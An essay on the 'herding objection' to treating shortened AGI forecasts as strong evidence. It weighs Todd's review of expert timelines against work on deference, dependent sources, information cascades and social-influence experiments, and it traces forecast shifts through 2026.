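# The herding objection to citing shortened AGI timelines

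## What Todd claimed and what the objection says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats people at most cognitive work. Forecasters disagree about exactly where that line lies, so each forecast uses its own definition. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Because the uncertainty is large, forecasters usually give a probability by a date, such as a 25% chance by 2030 or a 50% chance by 2045. A timeline shortens when those dates move earlier.

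People who cannot judge the technology for themselves tend to look at what better-placed people expect. By early 2025, company leaders, AI researchers and forecasters seemed to have moved their AGI forecasts earlier, and some writers cited this shift as a reason to take early AGI seriously. The herding objection is that these groups may have moved their forecasts towards other people's because those people held them, not because of new evidence about AI. If so, five groups shifting together may be much weaker evidence than five separate findings.

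### Todd's review of the forecasts

Benjamin Todd is a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice to people who want to do good on a large scale. In spring 2025 he published a long article, *The Case for AGI by 2030*, and a companion review of expert forecasts. The article argues mainly from the technology: more computing power, models that learn to reason, longer thinking time, and software that turns chatbots into agents. Todd put the chance that AI would have transformative effects by around 2030 at about 50%, but admitted that his estimate could vary from 30% to 80% depending on the day. He discussed expert opinion in one short section, where he called it striking that every group had shortened its estimates dramatically.

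The evidence for that remark is in Todd's (2025) review, *When do experts expect AGI to arrive?*, which he first published on 21 March. It now appears, with some newer figures, as 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Todd began by conceding that no experts can tell a layperson when AGI will come, and that there are only "different groups of experts with different weaknesses". He concluded that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years, that AGI before 2030 was within the range of expert opinion, even if many experts disagreed, and that none of the forecasts was reliable enough to rule early AGI in or out.

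Two of Todd's five groups are known for their views on AI and three for forecasting. Metaculus is a public website that combines its users' forecasts. Superforecasters are people with top records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on near-term political and economic questions. In 2022, 33 of them gave AGI forecasts in a tournament called the XPT. Samotsvety is a team of especially successful superforecasters who have engaged much more deeply with AI.

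| Group | Date of forecast | Definition of AGI | 25% chance by | Earlier forecast in the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders | January 2025 | Unclear | 2026 | No dated figure |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | AI does every task better or more cheaply than humans | about 2032 | 2022 survey; the median date was 13 years later |
| Metaculus forecasters | January 2025 | Four-part test that includes robotics | 2027 | 2020; median about 50 years away |
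| Superforecasters (XPT) | 2022 | Same as Metaculus | 2047 or 2048 | None |
| Samotsvety | 2023 | Same as Metaculus | about 2029 | 2022; later, but no figure |

"Every group" is too strong for these rows, because the XPT superforecasters appear with only one reading, which cannot show a shift. Todd discounted their answer partly because it predates ChatGPT, which led many other people to shorten their estimates. That is a fair reason to think the answer is out of date, but we can't infer from it what the same people would have answered later.

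Todd's evidence about company leaders comes from their public remarks. He quoted three chief executives, and in those quotes only Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave both an earlier and a later figure, going from "as soon as 10 years" in autumn 2024 to three to five years in January 2025. Sam Altman of OpenAI became more confident but didn't name a date. Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke in January 2025 of powerful capabilities within two to three years, but a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *The case for AGI by 2030* pointed out that he had also said two to three years in a 2023 interview. Another commenter replied that Amodei meant different thresholds. In 2023 he meant a model that could pass for a well-educated person in an hour's conversation, the commenter said, and more recently something closer to a "country of geniuses". Either way, Amodei's two remarks don't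 show that his predicted date moved earlier.

That leaves two groups for which the review gives the size of the shift. The researchers' median date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The Metaculus forecast went from about 50 years away in 2020 to about five, so the expected date moved some 40 years earlier. These large shifts describe the position in spring 2025, not a permanent trend. By February 2026 the Metaculus dates had moved two years later, and *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* records individual forecasters moving their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

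The groups also forecast different events. Todd thought the Metaculus test was too strict, because it requires robotic skills, and also too lax, because an AI could pass it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The researchers gave AI a 25% chance of doing all *tasks* better than people by the early 2030s, but only a 20% chance of automating all *occupations* by 2079. Todd found this hard to make sense of, since occupations are made up of tasks. So when two groups name nearby years, some of the agreement may be a coincidence of how the questions were worded.

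Todd did not need the groups to agree on a year. He argued that a minority view should still matter, comparing the situation to one in which 30% of experts say your plane is going to explode and 70% say it won't. In that case, he said, you should act as if the risk is significant rather than wait for a consensus. The percentages are hypothetical and are not estimates of how many experts expect AGI by 2030. This rule for acting under disagreement assumes that the worried experts have some grounds of their own for worrying.

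The review does little to check that assumption. Todd acknowledged that company leaders have an incentive to hype their work, that AI researchers had already made forecasts that proved wrong, that Metaculus seems to attract people who are unusually keen on AI, and that the XPT superforecasters knew little about the subject. But he assessed the groups separately. His list of weaknesses does not include the possibility that they had learned their views from one another, although he put "some weight on all the groups" in his overall judgement.

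### Where the objection comes from

Sam Clarke raised this worry before Todd's review, in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022). Clarke was addressing a community in which it had become fashionable to ask about other people's timelines. Clarke suspected that only a small fraction of the people who reported a timeline had formed their own view, and that the rest were deferring, which means adopting a view because someone else held it, without checking the reasons themselves.

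Deference is often sensible, and Clarke did not ask people to stop. The problem arises when someone who has deferred reports "median 2040" without saying whose estimate it is, and the listener counts it as an independent opinion. Everyone may then be updating on everyone else, while all the knowledge comes from "the same (e.g.) ten people". Ten is only an example, as Clarke had not counted, and the post ends with a link to a survey meant to find out whom people defer to.

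Clarke feared that people would hold their dates too firmly because they overestimated their evidence, and that the community could come to regard the question as largely settled because its members kept hearing the same views. Small circles might also converge on a date for no good reason. Clarke's modest remedy was for people to say whom they were deferring to and ask others how they reached their dates.

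Clarke's sample answers also show that dependence comes in degrees. One imagined respondent simply adopts the timeline of Ajeya Cotra, whose "biological anchors" report used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power AGI would need. Another spends half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's framework and gets a median of 2030, but hasn't checked most of the framework's assumptions. The second respondent has done some independent work, but if the framework is badly wrong, both will be wrong in the same direction.

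A harsher version appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in spring 2025, in a post predicting that AGI would neither exist nor be imminent on 1 January 2030. Most of the post's arguments concern the technology and the economy, but one concerns the forecasters. The author described them as an insular subculture, "a group of people just saying increasingly small numbers to each other", from ten years down to two. This was offered as an impression, without forecast histories to support it. A commenter called the description uncharitable and objected that the three most cited AI scientists all had relatively short timelines. That reply does not settle much, because the author doubted the value of agreement and the commenter responded by citing more people who agree.

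Some forecasters with short timelines take the herding problem seriously. One of them, commenting on Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines*, gave about a 25% chance that AI research and development would be fully automated within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. The commenter deliberately kept these numbers close to what they would believe without deferring to anyone, "to avoid deference cascades", but added that their views could never be fully independent because they came from talking to many people. Taking other experts into account moved the commenter's median somewhat later, though it also raised the probability of a very early date. This is one person's account, but it suggests that deferring to others doesn't always shorten timelines.

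Clarke wrote more than two years before Todd's review, and the forum post criticised a community without naming Todd. Readers who commented on Todd's article made different complaints. One argued that chief executives' statements are weak evidence because they have strong reasons to announce short timelines, and compared them to tobacco executives on the safety of tobacco. Another accused Todd of giving expert opinion more weight where it supported his thesis. A third complaint was that Metaculus is no better than a poll of enthusiasts. Todd answered several of these, and said that his argument did not rest on the executives' forecasts. All three complaints are about bias or selection, and none of these readers argued that the groups had copied one another. The herding objection to Todd therefore applies Clarke's general worry to Todd's particular evidence.

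### The argument and its two forms

Put together in this way, the objection runs as follows.

1. Company leaders, AI researchers and forecasters have moved their timelines closer, and writers such as Todd cite this as a reason to take early AGI seriously.
2. Forecasts that move together are strong evidence only to the extent that each one brings information or judgement that the others lack.
3. Members of these groups read one another's forecasts, talk to one another and rely on a small number of shared sources.
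4. Much of each group's movement therefore follows other people's forecasts and does not reflect anything new that the group has learned about AI.
5. So the joint movement is worth much less than the same number of separate findings.

The step from premise 3 to premise 4 is the most open to challenge. People in constant contact can still change their minds for their own reasons. They can also change their minds together because of common evidence, meaning public facts, such as the release of ChatGPT, that move several forecasters who do not copy one another. Todd largely explained the shifts this way. He thought the researchers had been as surprised by ChatGPT as everyone else, and he noted that Altman's change of tone coincided with OpenAI's results from o3, a model trained to reason, in December 2024.

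If five groups were responding to the same evidence, their forecasts would still count for less than five separate findings, since all five can misread one event in the same way. But this would be much less damaging than herding, because an outsider can examine ChatGPT or o3 and judge whether the forecasters drew the right lesson from it. If the forecasters were mostly following each other, an outsider would have no such event to examine.

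The weak form of the objection is that the shifts provide less evidence than they seem to. It requires only some copying or some reliance on shared sources, and Clarke's post supports only this form. The strong form is that the shifts provide no evidence, or are merely hype. It requires changing "much" in premise 4 to "all", which would mean that no group learned anything about AI between its earlier and later forecasts. That is hard to defend, given how much AI systems changed between 2020 and 2025.

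The word "hype" also implies bias, which is a separate accusation from herding. A chief executive who needs to attract investors has a motive to name an early date even if he has never read anyone else's forecast. The two problems combine only if researchers and forecasters then move towards the executives' dates, which could bias the forecasts of people with nothing to sell.

The strong form of the objection also undercuts expert support for a late date. The forum post appealed to expert opinion too, arguing that most AI experts and superforecasters expect AGI in something closer to 50 or 100 years. Those people also read one another, so if agreement among connected people is worthless, theirs is too. That leaves only the arguments about the technology itself. Todd wrote that he preferred to approach the question through those arguments anyway.

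The weak form damages some of Todd's conclusions more than others. It directly weakens his suggestion that so many groups moving at once is telling. It does less damage to his claim that expert opinion cannot rule early AGI in or out, because discounting the forecasts makes expert opinion a poorer guide in both directions. The damage to the plane comparison is somewhere in between. Suppose 30 out of 100 engineers expect an explosion, but only one of them has looked at the engine and the other 29 are repeating what that engineer told them. The passengers have only one inspection to go on, so they should be less alarmed than the headcount suggests. They would still want to know what the engineer saw, and whether any of the 70 unconcerned engineers had looked at the engine.

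## How much agreement is worth when forecasts are not independent

Agreement among forecasters is strong evidence when they would be unlikely to make the same mistake, so its value depends on why they agree. If several engineers gave the same opinion about a plane, its passengers would need to know how many separate inspections those opinions were based on. Readers of AGI forecasts have much the same problem.

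### Four reasons why groups move together

One reason forecasts may not be independent is copying, which the herding objection alleges. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* describes a student who cheats in a logic exam by looking at three equally good classmates' answers. Beth and Chad have one answer and Anna has the opposite. If Chad copied from Beth, the student should count this as one against one, not two against one.

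Forecasters can also agree because they share evidence, without copying each other. A second doctor who reads the same X-ray and reaches the same diagnosis protects the patient against a careless reading by the first, but not against the X-ray belonging to someone else.

Suppose Todd's five groups all moved their dates because of ChatGPT and the models that followed. That they reacted to real progress would be a good answer to the charge of copying, but their forecasts still wouldn't be independent, because they would all rest on the same evidence. Their agreement makes it less likely that any one group misread that evidence. It doesn't make it less likely that fast progress in chatbots is a poor guide to when AI will match people at most cognitive work, in which case all five groups will be wrong. Readers who have already shortened their own timelines because of ChatGPT also risk counting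 it twice if they shorten them again because the forecasters did.

Separate judgements of the same evidence still have some value. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, describe two experts who each read the same new book and accept its claim. An outsider who hears from both has more reason to believe the claim than one who hears from a single expert, because each expert used their own expertise to judge the book.

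People who have never met can also make the same mistake because they share a method or data. In another of Barnett's examples, Dawn tells the sex of chickens from their head movements, while millions of other people use their strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. Barnett argues that if Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an onlooker should treat the two answers as about equally likely, because the millions all used the same method. Forecasters who all put their numbers into the same model of computing power are in a similar position, though they can differ more because they choose their own inputs.

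The last reason is selection. A website that attracts AI enthusiasts will lean towards early dates even if its users never look at one another's forecasts. Selection explains early dates more easily than a shift towards them, but it can cause both. If newcomers expect AGI sooner than existing members do, the group's median will move earlier without anyone changing their mind.

### Counting the effective number of forecasts

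How often people agree does not measure how dependent their beliefs are. If Beth and Chad are each right five times out of six, they must agree at least two-thirds of the time, even if they work in separate rooms. Barnett therefore counts two beliefs as fully independent if, whether we suppose the claim is true or suppose it is false, learning what one person believes gives us no further information about what the other will believe. For numerical forecasts, this means checking whether the errors are correlated.

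Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied this problem mathematically. They showed that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, *n* forecasts are equally accurate and every pair of errors has the same correlation, ρ. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they are identical. Then:

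effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula is based on the error that remains after averaging. If each forecast has an error variance of σ², the average of *n* independent forecasts has a variance of σ²/n. If the errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The effective number is the number of independent forecasts whose average would have the same variance.

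Each forecast's error has a part it shares with the other forecasts and a part of its own. Averaging more forecasts shrinks the separate part but not the shared part, so if the errors have correlation ρ, the average can't be worth more than 1/ρ independent forecasts. When ρ is 0.6, two forecasts are worth 1.25 independent ones, five are worth 1.47, and a hundred are worth 1.66. Clemen and Winkler likewise found that the value of each further source can fall very rapidly.

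Suppose a reader starts with odds of 1 to 4 (20%) that AGI is near, and that each of five groups is twice as likely to shorten its timeline if AGI is near as if it is not. If the five shifts are independent, they double the odds five times, to 8 to 1 (89%). If all five groups passed on one shared signal, the odds double only once, to 1 to 2 (33%). For cases in between, if the signals are equally strong and normally distributed, the reader multiplies the odds by 2 raised to the power of the effective number.

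| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Effective number for five groups | Limit for any number of groups | Probability that AGI is near |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | None | 89% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 5 | 63% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 41% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 36% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% |

These percentages illustrate the effect of dependence and are not estimates of the real chance of early AGI. A correlation of only 0.2 removes more than a third of the rise from 20% to 89%, so even slight dependence makes agreement substantially weaker evidence. But copying alone cannot support the strong form of the herding objection. Even if four groups merely repeat the fifth, the reader should still move from 20% to 33%, because the fifth group's shift was informative.

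The strong form of the herding objection, that shortened timelines are no evidence that AGI is near, would follow only if forecasters were just as likely to shorten their timelines whether or not it was. That might be true of a chief executive trying to attract investors, in which case the executive's forecast would not change the odds that AGI is near.

Real groups won't fit the formula exactly. Two of the five might rely heavily on each other while a third ignores them both, and some groups know more than others. The formula also leaves out any shared bias that shifts all the groups' dates in a known direction. Still, it is a better starting point than counting groups.

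### Whether followers add anything

In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice should choose between experts who disagree, and whether to side with the larger group. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The agreement of a thousand followers is no extra evidence for the guru's opinion, since they would have agreed whether the guru was right or wrong.

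Goldman showed that this also applies to people who don't follow blindly. A second expert's agreement adds support only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Someone who agrees with the first expert 80% of the time, whether or not the first expert is right, adds nothing. The second expert must be able to catch some of the first one's mistakes, which they could do by investigating separately or by looking for flaws in the first expert's reasons.

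Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replied that Goldman's principle is not true in general, that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption, and that the examples of gurus and rumours are unconvincing. Coady also gave a qualified defence of judging by the number of experts on each side.

Jennifer Lackey's 2013 objection, as set out by Barnett, distinguishes between two ways of relying on others. Some people rely on a source critically, checking whether it is reliable, watching for signs of error and comparing what they hear with what they already know. Lackey argued that such a person's agreement adds support, even if they got their belief from someone else. Others simply parrot their source, but Lackey thought that we can dismiss them for being irrational, without needing a special rule about dependence.

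Barnett accepts much of this. Suppose Chad copies Beth's answer but checks it first, with a 50% chance of catching any mistake. If Beth is right five times out of six, we can be 83% confident in her answer alone. If Chad checks it and agrees, the figure rises to 91%, assuming he never spoils a correct answer. If he had worked out the same answer separately, with Beth's level of skill, it would be 96%. Critical deference is therefore worth something, though less than an independent answer.

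Barnett argues that we need a rule about dependence. The people who judge chickens by their strut are not irrational or copying anyone, but their agreement counts only once. If we already know that Chad has vetted Beth and found her reliable, his later agreement also adds nothing, because the vetting already gave us the extra reason to trust her.

Two more of Barnett's cases show how forecasts can look independent when they are not. In one, Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. He sometimes disagrees with Beth, and he is right more often than not, but anyone who knows Beth's answer learns nothing from his. Small differences between forecasters' dates therefore don't prove that the forecasters reached them separately. In the other case, Dawn asks three reliable friends and adopts the majority answer. Dawn may be more accurate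 than any of them, but Dawn's answer adds no information for someone who has already heard from all three. Similarly, a forecaster who averaged other people's published timelines could produce the best single number available, but it would still be wrong to count it as an additional independent forecast.

### How sensible people can follow one another into error

In an information cascade, people follow earlier choices and ignore what they know privately. Abhijit Banerjee published a model of this in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. In a simple version, people say in turn whether AGI will come early or late. Each has a private clue that is right two times out of three, and each hears the earlier answers but not the clues behind them.

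1. The first person's clue points to "early", so they answer "early".
2. The second person's clue also points to "early", and they give the same answer. If it had pointed to "late", the two clues would have cancelled out, and we can assume that the second person would have gone with their own.
3. The third person's clue points to "late". But the earlier answers reveal two clues for "early", which outweigh one for "late", so the third person answers "early" too.
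4. The fourth person realises that the third would have said "early" whatever their clue was, and so learns nothing from that answer. This leaves the fourth person in the same position as the third, and everyone afterwards is in that position as well.

A hundred people can all agree based on only two clues. With these numbers, one cascade in five settles on the wrong answer, even though nobody has acted foolishly. If the hundred had pooled their clues, most of the clues would almost certainly have pointed to the right answer.

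A pure cascade is less likely among AGI forecasters, because they give probabilities rather than just answering "early" or "late". Someone who says 30% when everyone else says 60% has revealed some private information, and many forecasters also publish their reasons. One striking piece of public news can reverse a cascade, because so little information supports it. Even so, in the model, agreement among a long line of people may be hardly better evidence than agreement among the first few.

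### What happens when people see each other's estimates

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested how seeing other people's answers affected the estimates of 144 students in Zurich. In groups of 12, the students answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the police had recorded in 2006. They gave five estimates for each question and earned money for being close to the truth, so they had no reason to conform for its own sake. They saw nobody else's answers for two of the questions, the group's average after each round for another two, and everyone's estimates for the last two.

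When the students could see other answers, their estimates moved closer together, but the error of the group's combined estimate did not fall significantly. The truth also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range, where an outsider would be less likely to look for it. Even so, the students' confidence rose more on these questions than on the two where they saw no other answers.

The students were not necessarily worse off individually. The average squared error of individual estimates equals the squared error of the group's average plus the variance of the estimates. If the variance falls and the group's error stays the same, the students' estimates must have become more accurate on average. The outsider loses by taking the narrow range of answers as a sign of accuracy.

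In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) got a more encouraging result. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal or the share of a crowd wearing hats. Participants answered once alone and then revised their answers twice. In 13 decentralised networks of 40 people, each person saw the average answer of four others. The error of the group's mean fell in 12 of the 13 networks, and on average it dropped from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations. It barely changed in the control groups, where people revised without seeing others' answers.

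The groups improved because people with larger errors tended to revise their answers more, which pulled the average towards the initially more accurate answers. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018), a dissertation that includes this experiment, argued that Lorenz and colleagues had too little data to detect such an improvement.

Becker and colleagues also set up 13 centralised networks. In each, 39 people saw only one central person's answer. When that person's first estimate was on the same side of the group's average as the truth, the group's error fell from 0.56 to 0.32, and when it was on the other side, the error rose from 0.84 to 1.01. Accuracy on one question hardly predicted accuracy on another, so these groups were mostly relying on luck. If AGI forecasters all watch one prominent person, they may be taking a similar risk, although a real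 expert should be right more consistently than a randomly chosen participant.

Decentralised influence isn't always better, though. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including the two described here. They found that centralised groups did better when a few of the first estimates were extremely high, because those few can distort a simple average. Forecasts of AGI dates may well have this shape, since some people expect AGI within a few years and others think it is a century away.

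The two main experiments had different results on whether influence makes a group more accurate, but in both it made the group look more accurate than it was. In Becker and colleagues' decentralised networks, the error of the mean fell by about a tenth, while the spread fell by 43%, from 0.96 to 0.55 standard deviations. The error was smaller than the spread before people saw other answers and larger afterwards. An outsider who judged the group's accuracy by how closely its members agreed would have been too confident in the final answers, even though they were better than the first ones.

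## Do the groups copy one another? Surveys and forecast histories

Nobody controls what AGI forecasters see the way researchers controlled who saw which answers in the Zurich and online experiments, so the evidence on whether forecasters copy one another is patchier. Much of it consists of the reasons forecasters give and the dates on which their forecasts changed.

### What researchers and Metaculus users can see

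AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys AI researchers individually. For its 2023 survey, it wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 answered. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming people at every task by 2047. In the 2022 survey, that date was 2060, so this is the 13-year shift that Todd cited. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the date had moved by only one year.

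Respondents did not see each other's answers, but the invitation linked to earlier surveys, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its method, so they could have looked up the last result. The bigger difficulty is that in 2023 researchers saw what ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do and, at the same time, learned something about their colleagues' views from two widely signed public letters about the dangers of AI.

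For 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys, the 50% date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later, which doesn't look like people shortening every date because the mood had changed. But the big shifts came on the broadest questions, where researchers have the least evidence to go on besides the mood. The wording of the question also made a large difference. Researchers who named a year for a given probability put the 50% date 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. Both answers were earlier than the 2022 result, so the shift is real, but people whose dates depend that much on wording probably don't hold them firmly. On balance, the survey results weakly support common evidence over copying.

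It also stops in 2023. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review of the field, still used the 2023 figures.

Metaculus users, by contrast, can see the group's forecast. On *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), the community's median and quartiles appear next to the user's own forecast. This resembles the questions on which the Zurich students saw their group's average, and it makes copying easy. It doesn't show that anyone copies, since users can disagree with the median. Selection is also possible, because the number of forecasters rose from about 1,500 in early 2025 to about 1,800 that autumn.

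### Whom forecasters say they follow

In October 2022, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a forum where AI is often discussed, answered a survey linked from Clarke's post on deference. They named the people they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. Clarke (2023) found in *Deference on AI timelines* that the two most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each named at least twice as often as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky were the next most common. Clarke grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views seemed to depend on similar assumptions or arguments.

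This is direct evidence of deference, and the true amount may be higher. Clarke suspected that some of the less popular people named were deferring to the popular ones, and a commenter pointed out that people like to say they have worked out their own view. But anyone could take the survey, so the 91 respondents may not be typical even of the two forums' users.

The respondents are also not one of Todd's five groups. Clarke was surprised by how little weight they gave to Metaculus and the AI Impacts surveys, which suggests that those two sources were not the main influences on this community. The survey therefore supports the claim that people copy one another within a circle of interested people, but it provides little evidence about copying between company leaders, researchers and forecasters.

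### What discussion does to disagreement

Some forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) read other groups' forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament over four months in 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed and revised them in teams. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) quotes from the teams' written reasons. One team noted that Cotra had shortened her timeline, that the Metaculus date had fallen by 15 years in recent months, and that the AI Impacts date had moved too. The team suggested that without strong contrary arguments "it may be wise to defer somewhat" to people who had studied the question.

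Cotra had moved her 50% date for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact like the Industrial Revolution's, from 2050 to 2040. Anyone who deferred to her would have moved ten years too, without learning anything new about AI. Yet the same team thought Metaculus was underestimating how hard it would be for one system to do several difficult tasks. The superforecasters as a whole didn't move far towards the dates they were reading. Their median for an advanced AI system that could pass four tests was 2060, while Metaculus's forecasts were 2028 for a weaker version of the test and 2040 for a stronger one.

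Within the tournament, opinions converged, at least among superforecasters. One question asked how likely the philosopher Nick Bostrom was to affirm by various dates that AGI exists. The standard deviation of the superforecasters' estimates fell by 42%, while that of the AI experts' estimates rose by 207%. On the question of when advanced AI would arrive, the superforecasters' standard deviation fell by 38% and the experts' rose by 35%.

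The 207% comes from only five experts, so one or two people could have produced it. The superforecasters' convergence is better evidence because about 30 people answered each question, but it fits persuasion as well as copying. The teams exchanged arguments, and the organisers offered prizes for good ones. But the organisers also used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other skilled forecasters' answers and so gives them a reason to consider each other's opinions. The forecasting closed a month before ChatGPT appeared, so none of this convergence can explain the shortening that followed.

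*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a later study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about it, to help the two groups understand each other. For eight weeks in spring 2023, they read, argued online and met on video calls. The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to the risk after GPT-4, which is shared evidence from outside the study.

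These forecasts concern catastrophe, not the arrival of AGI, and the organisers picked people who disagreed strongly, so the participants may have been unusually hard to persuade. Still, the result counts against the idea that forecasters converge whenever they talk. However, both camps thought that learning whether their peers had changed their minds by 2030 would be highly informative. Rosenberg and colleagues thought this was mostly because a trusted peer's change of mind would signal surprising news, and less because people would conform. That is a sensible reason to follow others, but if everyone follows for that reason, one change of mind can shift many more forecasts than the news behind it justifies.

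### The swings of 2025 and 2026

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, tried to explain why forecasts moved later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. In a January 2026 essay for 80,000 Hours, he reported that the Metaculus date for general AI had moved from July 2031 to November 2033 in a year.

His explanation was mostly technical. Companies had trained models to reason on maths and coding problems, where a computer can check the answer. They had hoped the skill would carry over to messier work, such as organising an event, but it mostly didn't. Much of the improvement had also come from letting models think for longer, which looked too expensive to repeat on the same scale. Anyone following the field could have learned these things without copying a forecast, so his explanation favours common evidence over copying.

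The mood was already changing when Wiblin published. Programmers had found that Anthropic's newest coding agents could finish substantial projects alone, and in February he added an update saying that timelines were suddenly short again. He wrote that some of the change was "likely hype feeding on itself", and he expected the mood to change more than the technology had. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July, Wiblin (2026) went further, saying that moods had jumped up and down since 2021 "somewhat independently of the underlying technical reality".

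Wiblin had some evidence for this. An index by the research group Epoch AI, which combines results from about 40 benchmarks, shows AI improving at a fast and fairly steady pace since September 2024, with no slump in 2025, when timelines lengthened. Forecasters may have had good reasons to look beyond the index, but Wiblin has since retreated from one of the reasons he gave. A new analysis found that AI's costs on a set of software tasks had stayed at about 3% of the cost of human labour, so the cost of longer thinking was less of an obstacle than he had believed. People who shared that worry would all have been too pessimistic for the same reason, without copying each other's dates. Wiblin's remark about mood suggests copying, but it is one well-placed observer's impression, and he didn't measure how much of each swing was due to mood.

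The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes its reasons in much more detail. During 2025 it corrected its model to allow for AI research getting harder as the easy discoveries run out, which added one or two years to its dates, according to Wiblin. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought the dates forward. The update forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Most of the reasons for the change were new models' results on tests by METR, an organisation that measures how long a software task AI can complete. The group also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies, who kept saying in public and in private that automated AI research was coming soon. Company insiders therefore influenced the forecast directly, though only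 weakly by the group's own account.

| Time of forecast | Metaculus: general AI | Kokotajlo: automated coder | Lifland: automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | November 2033 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| March–April 2026 | September 2032 | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| July–August 2026 | November 2030 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The March figure for Metaculus comes from a copy that Longterm Wiki saved. The most recent figure, 8 November 2030, comes from a list of questions on Metaculus in about July. The dates in all three columns get earlier at both steps, but AI Futures also changed what it was forecasting. From August, it assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

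The August forecasts, published in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, include an open case of deference. Kokotajlo read the data as showing that the speed-up programmers get from AI was doubling about every 3.6 months. He used five months, partly because Eli Lifland and another researcher he respected thought the growth was slower, so deference made a short timeline longer. Kokotajlo was also struck that three forecasting methods gave him nearly the same date "independently". But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes in a note that the authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The agreement between the methods is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, for much the same reason that agreement between forecasters is.

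In November the group changed its forecasts again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all six authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments slowed development substantially. They defined this as AI that a company would prefer to the best human researchers working without AI. In August, three of the authors had disagreed by more than two years about when an easier milestone, an automated coder, would arrive.

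The biggest single reason was a METR report, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Even under the group's most aggressive model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. The record offers no clearer case of common evidence, and the group was right to treat it as important. But such agreement can add little. METR said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, and if its central estimate is too high, all six forecasts are probably too early.

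A chart that a LessWrong user posted in April 2026 follows a wider set of people, each with at least two dated forecasts. Across 2025, only Todd moved earlier, while several others moved later, so he at least wasn't following them. Between January and April 2026, everyone on the chart who changed their forecast moved earlier. Either copying or common evidence could explain that shared direction. The chart's author did write that seeing other people's updates was a reason to update. That may be reasonable, but an outsider shouldn't count an update made for that reason as further evidence.

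### Far apart but moving the same way

The groups' dates are further apart than they should be if the groups were copying one another closely. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, surveyed its regular LEAP panel in April and May 2026. Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), defines AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the expert's median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

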